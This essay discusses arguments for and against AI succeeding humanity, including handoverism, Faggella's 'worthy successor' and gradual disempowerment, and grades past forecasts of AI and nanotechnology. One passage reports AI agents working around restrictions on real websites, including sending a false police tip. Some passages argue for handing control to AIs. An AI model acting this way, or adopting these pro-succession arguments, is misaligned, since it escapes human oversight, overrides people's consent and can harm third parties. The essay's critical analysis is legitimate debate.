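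The six-week delay itself achieves very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and other companies are continuing theirs.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer of an agreement was serious, and would resume it only if negotiations failed, and then slowly. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

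They disagree largely about Sutton's step 1. If the major powers can't reach a deal, a cautious company or country can at most slow down until its rivals catch up. So far, the only restraint has been a short delay and some proposals. That is weak evidence that people will stop machines from taking over, but it counts against the claim that nobody with power over the technology wants to limit it.

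### Handing over on purpose

Some people fear that AI companies plan to let AIs take charge in the hope that they will do it well. Critics call this plan "handoverism". In late 2026, Axios reported that executives at other companies were attacking the view, which they considered common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems.

Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes Amodei's response in full. Amodei calls turning government over to AI a terrible idea. He writes that advocates of autocracy have always claimed it makes faster and better decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, people shouldn't trade self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to rule by AI. He distinguishes handing over government from letting AI complete tasks such as designing a drug or writing software.

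Gradual disempowerment makes the distinction harder to maintain. A finance minister might receive a budget from an AI each year and at first change much of it. If her changes usually make things worse, after ten years she might sign it unread. She would still have the legal power to refuse, and nobody would have handed over the government, but it would be odd to say that she decides the budget.

Mowshowitz doubts that the companies have any workable plan for keeping control of superintelligence. He thinks not building it is the only way to avoid a handover without ending up with something at least as bad. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, hopes that people can stay in control by using trustworthy AIs to monitor the others and keep the dangerous ones behind. His approach would also need a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz says he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

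An essay published by Forethought openly defends handing control to AIs. It argues that AIs could be more virtuous than people and better at making decisions, and that only they could keep up with the choices an intelligence explosion would require. It favours AIs that reflect on moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. Human control could lock in today's moral mistakes. If the rulers of 1700 had been able to make their values permanent, slavery might still be legal almost everywhere.

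But people gave up slavery without handing control to a wiser species, so the example also shows that human institutions can correct themselves. Somebody would have to establish that the AIs were more virtuous before giving them power that people couldn't take back. A machine that can change its priorities in response to a good argument might also change them in response to a bad one that nobody else is clever enough to refute.

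### Children of the mind

Those who welcome succession often describe the machines as our children, an idea Moravec named in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent machines to work for people for a while and then seek their own fortunes, as grown children do, while their aged parents "silently fade away". He thought little would be lost, because the machines would carry on what people had begun.

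In the most sympathetic version of machines succeeding people, nobody dies early. If women everywhere had 1.4 children on average, as in several rich countries today, the population would shrink by about a third in each generation. After twenty generations, or roughly six hundred years, it would have fallen from eight billion to about 2.4 million. Everyone in those generations could have lived a long and comfortable life with the machines' help. Anyone who objects to this future has to give a reason other than killing or coercion.

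Sutton says that people can choose whether to regard AIs as offspring and celebrate their achievements, or regard them as strangers and be horrified. He places the change among four great stages of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things.

Patel agrees with Sutton's four steps but doesn't share the comfort Sutton takes from kinship. Patel points out that the Nazis were human, and that nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of Nazis because they were family. Sutton also argues that people should be open to change because the world is in a pretty bad state. Patel answers that someone living under the tsar could reasonably have wanted change and still asked what kind the Bolsheviks had in mind.

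Patel's own comparison is with bringing up children. Good parents don't plan a daughter's career in detail, but they do try to raise her to be honest and to refuse to do harm. This keeps the appeal of Moravec's metaphor and adds a duty to shape character, which Moravec mostly leaves out. Neither mentions that the metaphor is limited because human children inherit the capacity for joy, boredom and affection without anybody arranging it, while a machine inherits only what its training happens to give it.

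### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm and hosts the podcast on which Rees appeared, has defined what he calls a "worthy successor" to humanity. According to TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, such a successor would have to exceed all of humanity in capability, intelligence, ability to survive and, as a result, moral value. Faggella imagines it keeping "the torch of life" alight by spreading through the galaxies.

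At a 2025 symposium reported by Wired, Faggella emphasised two qualities, consciousness and autopoiesis. In biology, autopoiesis means a system's ability to create and maintain itself, and Faggella uses it for the ability to keep evolving and finding new kinds of experience. Rees sets a similar condition. According to the title of his interview with Faggella, "we should step aside" if the machines are conscious. He thinks losing our species would be less of a tragedy than wasting the chance to start something much more varied and powerful.

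The reasoning is quite strong if one accepts its starting point. Most people think a human life matters more than a mouse's because people can experience and do more. If so, it is hard to see why beings that could experience and do more than people would not matter more still. Even someone who values humanity for its own sake might want a successor if an incurable disease were about to kill everyone, since otherwise the planet would be empty.

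Faggella's criteria also exclude most of the machines that might take over. A system that pursued a trivial goal very efficiently could exceed people in capability, intelligence and the ability to survive, and still be worth nothing in his sense. Three of his four comparisons would show only that the machine was powerful, and people would have to judge its moral value separately. Faggella's "subsequently" suggests that this value follows from the other three, which a critic would deny.

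Consciousness is just as difficult to check, because tests of behaviour can't show whether a machine has it. People could therefore let themselves be replaced by a machine that talked movingly about its inner life but had none, and the galaxies would fill with activity that nobody experienced.

Waiting would lose very little by comparison, since a delay of a thousand years would use up about one five-millionth of the time the Sun has left. Someone who wants a worthy successor for the sake of the next few billion years should therefore favour caution at least as much as someone who wants no successor at all. The exception is a successionist who thinks humanity is likely to destroy itself before it builds one, and that argument needs its own evidence.

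### What the critics say

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel calls for a new humanism before the "AI successionists" win. Her article opens with Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, who wants AI to remain a tool that helps people flourish. This position is compatible with very powerful AI, but not with the idea that people are only a means of producing something better.

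It is unclear how many people in the industry hold that idea. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes an essay in which David A. Price calls such people "cheerful apocalyptics". The examples are striking, but they don't show how common the view is. Altman and Amodei both now say in public that people should stay in charge.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why the view might spread anyway. People who build AI while believing it could end humanity feel an uncomfortable conflict, and a philosophy that treats the replacement as good news lets them see themselves as heroes again. This is plausible, but it doesn't make the philosophy wrong, since fear of death could just as easily explain why people oppose succession.

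The objection from consent is more serious. Billions of living people would bear the consequences of succession, and hardly any of them have agreed to it. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* applies this objection even to Amodei, who says he wants democratic control of AI. The article argues that a democratic process would start with the question of whether to build human-level AI at all, whereas the companies ask people only how they would like it to behave. Amodei told CBS that he would accept some kind of joint oversight by elected governments, but that it would take years.

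Sutton observes that most people already have no say over nuclear weapons or even their own governments. That is true, but it is a better argument for giving people more influence than for taking away what they have. Successionists can also point out that nobody voted for the Industrial Revolution, and that no generation asks its grandparents for permission to change the world. But grandchildren don't usually dispossess living grandparents. A machine takeover would not meet the objection, but Moravec's slow fading would if people really chose it at each stage and had other options.

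Other critics oppose succession without claiming that machines are worth less than people. *Why I am not a successionist* concedes that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to defend, but opposes succession on the basis of a preference for humankind, much as people prefer their own relatives to similar strangers. Finneron-Burns gave a related reply about kinship. Successionists can point out that racists have defended themselves in the same way. But declining to give strangers your house is different from harming them, and refusing to build a successor harms nobody, because the successor doesn't exist yet.

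Something can be inevitable without being good. Everyone will die, but that doesn't justify murder. If succession were inevitable, nobody would need to help bring it about, and people could spend their effort on making it less painful. If it isn't, claiming that it is may weaken efforts to prevent it.

Sutton doesn't rely on inevitability alone. Late in the interview, he adds that any change should be voluntary. This is an important concession, because voluntary change requires that people be able to refuse. If enough of them could stop the change by refusing, step 1 of his argument would no longer hold.

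## How the dated predictions have fared

How long people have to decide depends on when the machines arrive. Forecasters have been naming dates since at least 1950, and some of those dates have passed, so those forecasts can be checked. The earliest forecasts for AI were decades too soon, but those from the 1990s onwards are roughly on schedule. Forecasts for atomically precise manufacturing (APM) have mostly failed.

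### Forecasts for AI

Many predictions of when AI will arrive are based on predictions of when computers will be powerful enough. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina with robot vision programs that do the same job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions a second. Moravec expected a computer that fast to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

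| Forecaster | Claim | What would count as success | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | More likely than not, an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | A machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity by the end of 2000 | Wrong |
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years; surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any route | The thirty years ended in 2023 without it; 2030 is still open and looks reachable |
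| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap hardware to match the brain in the 2020s | 10^14 instructions a second for about $1,000 | Roughly right |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Hardware to match the brain for $1,000 by 2020 | 10^16 calculations a second for $1,000 | Wrong, and still not true |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 | A machine that matches the range of human intelligence and passes a demanding Turing test | Open, and on schedule |
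| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | New machines that year with a billion times the power of all human intelligence in 2005 | Open, but hardware has improved too slowly for this version |

Good gave a probability, so one miss doesn't prove that his estimate was unreasonable. Vinge's thirty-year deadline passed in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 was not superhuman in general, but Vinge had predicted only the means to create superhuman intelligence, and a generous reader could argue that the methods already existed.

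Moravec's hardware prediction has fared better than Kurzweil's, mainly because Kurzweil assumed that matching the brain would take more computing power. In 2025 Nvidia launched a $749 graphics card that does about 4.4 × 10^13 standard arithmetic operations a second, and several times as many at the lower precision that AI programs often use. At that price, $1,000 buys a little over half of Moravec's target at standard precision, and more than all of it at low precision. Kurzweil's target was a hundred times higher. The price trend itself was fairly predictable. Grace (2015), of AI Impacts, found that hardware prices were then close to the trend Moravec had projected in 1997.

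Moravec's earlier forecast was much too early. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s he estimated that the brain performs 10^12 operations a second, and thought an effort like the Apollo programme could produce a computer that fast in about ten years. By the late 1990s he had raised his estimate a hundredfold and moved the date to about 2030. Colleagues had found even his first estimate horribly pessimistic. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough, and joked that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

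Moravec also wrongly expected AI research to wait for cheap machines, because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial human when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. AI companies instead spent billions of dollars on data centres, because they could train a model once and sell its work to millions of customers. Moravec could have made this argument from the same paper, which described large computers at a factory training a program that the makers would then copy into many robots.

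### What AI can do at the end of 2026

Whether Kurzweil's 2029 forecast comes true depends on what "human level" means. Machines have already passed an easy version of the Turing test. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to act like a particular sort of person. The judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on a harder version, in which judges interview each candidate for two hours.

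AI models have also improved quickly on tests of reasoning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its unfamiliar environments, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent. Astra scored 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so a model's score depends partly on the software around it. On the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, the best-known reasoning model of May 2025 scored 3 per cent, while Astra scored 95.8 per cent.

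Developers may partly have been aiming at a famous test, but that can hardly explain all that the models have achieved, since they also produced the mathematical proofs of 2026, which nobody could have trained them to repeat.

AI is much less reliable than its best results suggest. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Google researchers collected 544 questions that people find easy and that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Even small error rates matter in long jobs, because a machine that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time will finish twenty steps without a mistake only about 54 per cent of the time, unless it notices its errors.

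AI agents also don't reliably stop when they should. Anthropic reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police.

Current AI does not meet Good's definition. It can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but it can still misread a picture that a child would understand. Three years remain until Kurzweil's deadline, however, and recent progress makes his date look reasonable. The date now seems easier to defend than a claim in 2005 that it was absurdly early.

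### Forecasts for nanotechnology

Drexler has always been reluctant to give dates. At a US Senate hearing in 1992, he told Al Gore that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave but not how fast a research programme would progress. He then said that fifteen years would not be surprising for major, large-scale applications.

In *Wired* in 1993, Drexler predicted that molecular-sized computer parts would arrive around 2015, according to Elon University's archive of predictions. According to the Foresight Institute, which grew out of Drexler's ideas, he advised people in 1994 to allow twenty years if they were counting on the benefits of nanotechnology, and ten if they were worried about a competitor getting it first. Both figures are cautious, since the first group risks more by expecting the technology too early and the second by expecting it too late. Kurzweil (2003), in *The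 Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected "full-scale nanotechnology in the 2020s".

| Forecaster | Claim | What would count as success | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1992 | Large-scale applications in fifteen years would not be surprising | APM in large-scale use by about 2007 | Did not happen |
| Drexler, 1993 | Molecular-sized devices around 2015 | A million supercomputers of 1993 in a pocket | Wrong; a phone now matches perhaps a few dozen |
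| Drexler, 1994 | Plan on ten or twenty years | Working APM between about 2004 and 2014 | Did not happen |
| Kurzweil, 2003 and 2005 | Molecular assembly in use in the 2020s, with advanced nanotechnology most likely in 2025 | A table-top device that makes almost any product from cheap materials | 2025 has passed; no prototype exists with three years left |
| Drexler and Chris Phoenix, about 2015 | Possible within a decade, given substantial investment and an agreed route | APM about ten years after such a programme starts | Untested, because no such programme followed |

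Kurzweil's forecast for the 2020s could still come true, but only with extraordinary progress in the next three years. The most advanced published mechanosynthesis has produced a pattern of 18 carbon atoms. Researchers in atomically precise manufacturing have no equivalent of GPT-4, a limited but useful product that thousands of companies could buy and build on.

Drexler's method is not well suited to predicting dates. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson praises him for working out what physical law allows, but points out that this gives little indication of how soon people will achieve it. Drexler's conclusions are compatible with technology improving at its present rate for another few centuries, or ten times more slowly for thousands of years.

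Kurzweil used a trend in miniaturisation to date atomically precise manufacturing (APM), but the trend led only to nanotechnology in the ordinary sense. He observed that the smallest features of manufactured devices were shrinking by a factor of four per decade, and concluded that most electronic and many mechanical technologies would be below 100 nanometres by the 2020s. Electronics had already reached that scale when he was writing. But making features smaller does not give control over where each atom goes, which APM requires.

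Drexler told Open Philanthropy that a lack of agreement about feasibility and methods was stalling APM, while Richard Jones mainly blamed its slow progress on the difficulty of the science. Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field, a tiny sum compared with the cost of AI. More money might have brought APM closer, but nobody can tell by how much.

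In about 2018, the Foresight Institute discussed a forecast by the historian James Burke, who expected kits for home "nano-fabricators" to start spreading in 2040, then about 22 years away, and everyone to have one by 2042. The institute asked whether atomically precise manufacturing (APM) always appears to be twenty years away.

### Marking the forecasters

Kurzweil has graded his own predictions and judged most of them correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that in one count of 108 predictions for 2009, he rated 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, a total of 94 per cent. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reviewed a longer list of 147 from the same book and counted 127 as correct.

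In *Assessing Kurzweil*, the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong divided Kurzweil's book into 172 predictions and asked nine volunteers to rate them. They rated 42 per cent true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false, and could not decide about the rest. A separate group of volunteers rated 30 per cent true and 57 per cent false. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse, with about half of the ratings from 34 assessors plainly "false".

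A forecaster's score depends heavily on how the predictions are counted. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true. Counting them separately makes Kurzweil half right, even though he was wrong about intelligent roads, the more interesting claim. A forecaster could also score three times for one trend by predicting faster laptops, phones and supercomputers.

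Armstrong still thought Kurzweil's results were much better than chance. That seems likely, because detailed predictions about the next ten years are usually wrong, but nobody has worked out what score chance would give. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) likewise found Kurzweil's predictions surprisingly good and his own assessment of them very inaccurate. The scores from outside assessors are decent for a futurist, but they don't justify trusting any particular date he gives.

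Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The dates often differed by fifty years. The most common choice was 15 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to interest people but far enough away that the forecaster is unlikely to be proved wrong soon. They also found little support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

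Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts did no better than non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had misread a spreadsheet column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority as recording whether an expert had made it. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. After the correction, 27 per cent of AI researchers' predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent of futurists' and 54 per cent of those from people working specifically on general AI. Predictions still clustered in that range, but much less among ordinary AI researchers.

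Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for bad forecasts also holds up. People learn to predict well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone forecasting human-level AI may wait decades. Insights are also harder to predict than the results of steady work. Their example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which they guessed was probably not imminent and which came fourteen years later.

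### What forecasters expect now

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his view in November, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil was cautious about the timing despite having helped make the case that automation could cause explosive growth.

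Patel and Erdil are partly forecasting different things, since an AI could match every expert in 2030 even if no one had built the robots to replace bricklayers. Cotra and Lee disagree about a more demanding milestone, self-sufficient AI. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median is fifty years.

Researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The combined answers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, compared with 2060 in a survey the year before. But when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see how both answers could be right. The respondents also had not seen the results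 of 2025 and 2026.

Current forecasts vary widely, but they have moved earlier. Serious forecasters now disagree about whether AI will surpass human experts in a few years or a few decades, and fewer people say it never will.

### What a correct date would show

Suppose a reader gives Kurzweil's theory a 20 per cent chance of being right, and thinks human-level AI by 2029 is 60 per cent likely if the theory is right and 20 per cent likely if it is wrong. If the AI arrives by then, the reader should raise their estimate for the theory to about 43 per cent, which still leaves it more likely wrong than right.

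A forecaster can also be right by luck. If people in every decade say that AI is twenty years away, those who say it twenty years before AI arrives will seem to have had foresight, even though they used the same method as everyone who was wrong.

Kurzweil deserves credit for giving reasons for his prediction of human-level AI by 2029 and keeping to it for decades. He was right that cheaper computing would matter enormously. But he also expected scientists to have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and thought these would supply many of the methods for AI. Scientists are still struggling to model a fly's brain, and AI was developed without such models. If AI does reach human level by 2029, he will have predicted the date correctly for reasons that were only partly right.

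Kurzweil used the same theory to predict that biotechnology would be able to overcome most major diseases by the end of the 2010s and that nanotechnology would mature in the 2020s. Slower progress in medicine and APM counts against a general law of accelerating returns, just as progress in AI counts in its favour. The record fits his narrower claim about computing much better than the claim that everything important will soon improve like computing.

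Vinge predicted both the arrival of superhuman AI and the end of the human era "shortly after". If superhuman AI arrives before 2030, he will have judged its timing very well, but the second prediction could still fail because it depends on what the AI can build and who controls it.

The physical part alone could take a long time, and the date of superhuman AI doesn't determine how long. Suppose AI surpasses the best experts in every field at the start of 2030. If the number of factory robots keeps growing at 9 per cent a year until then, there will be about 7 million of them, mostly fixed arms. If the number then began doubling every year, as Forethought thinks a fully automated industry could manage, it would reach 5 billion in about 2040. At the present growth rate, it would take until about 2106.

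Nobody can extrapolate a date for when control will pass from humans to machines, because the transfer has no growth rate to project. It could happen before or after machines can maintain themselves.
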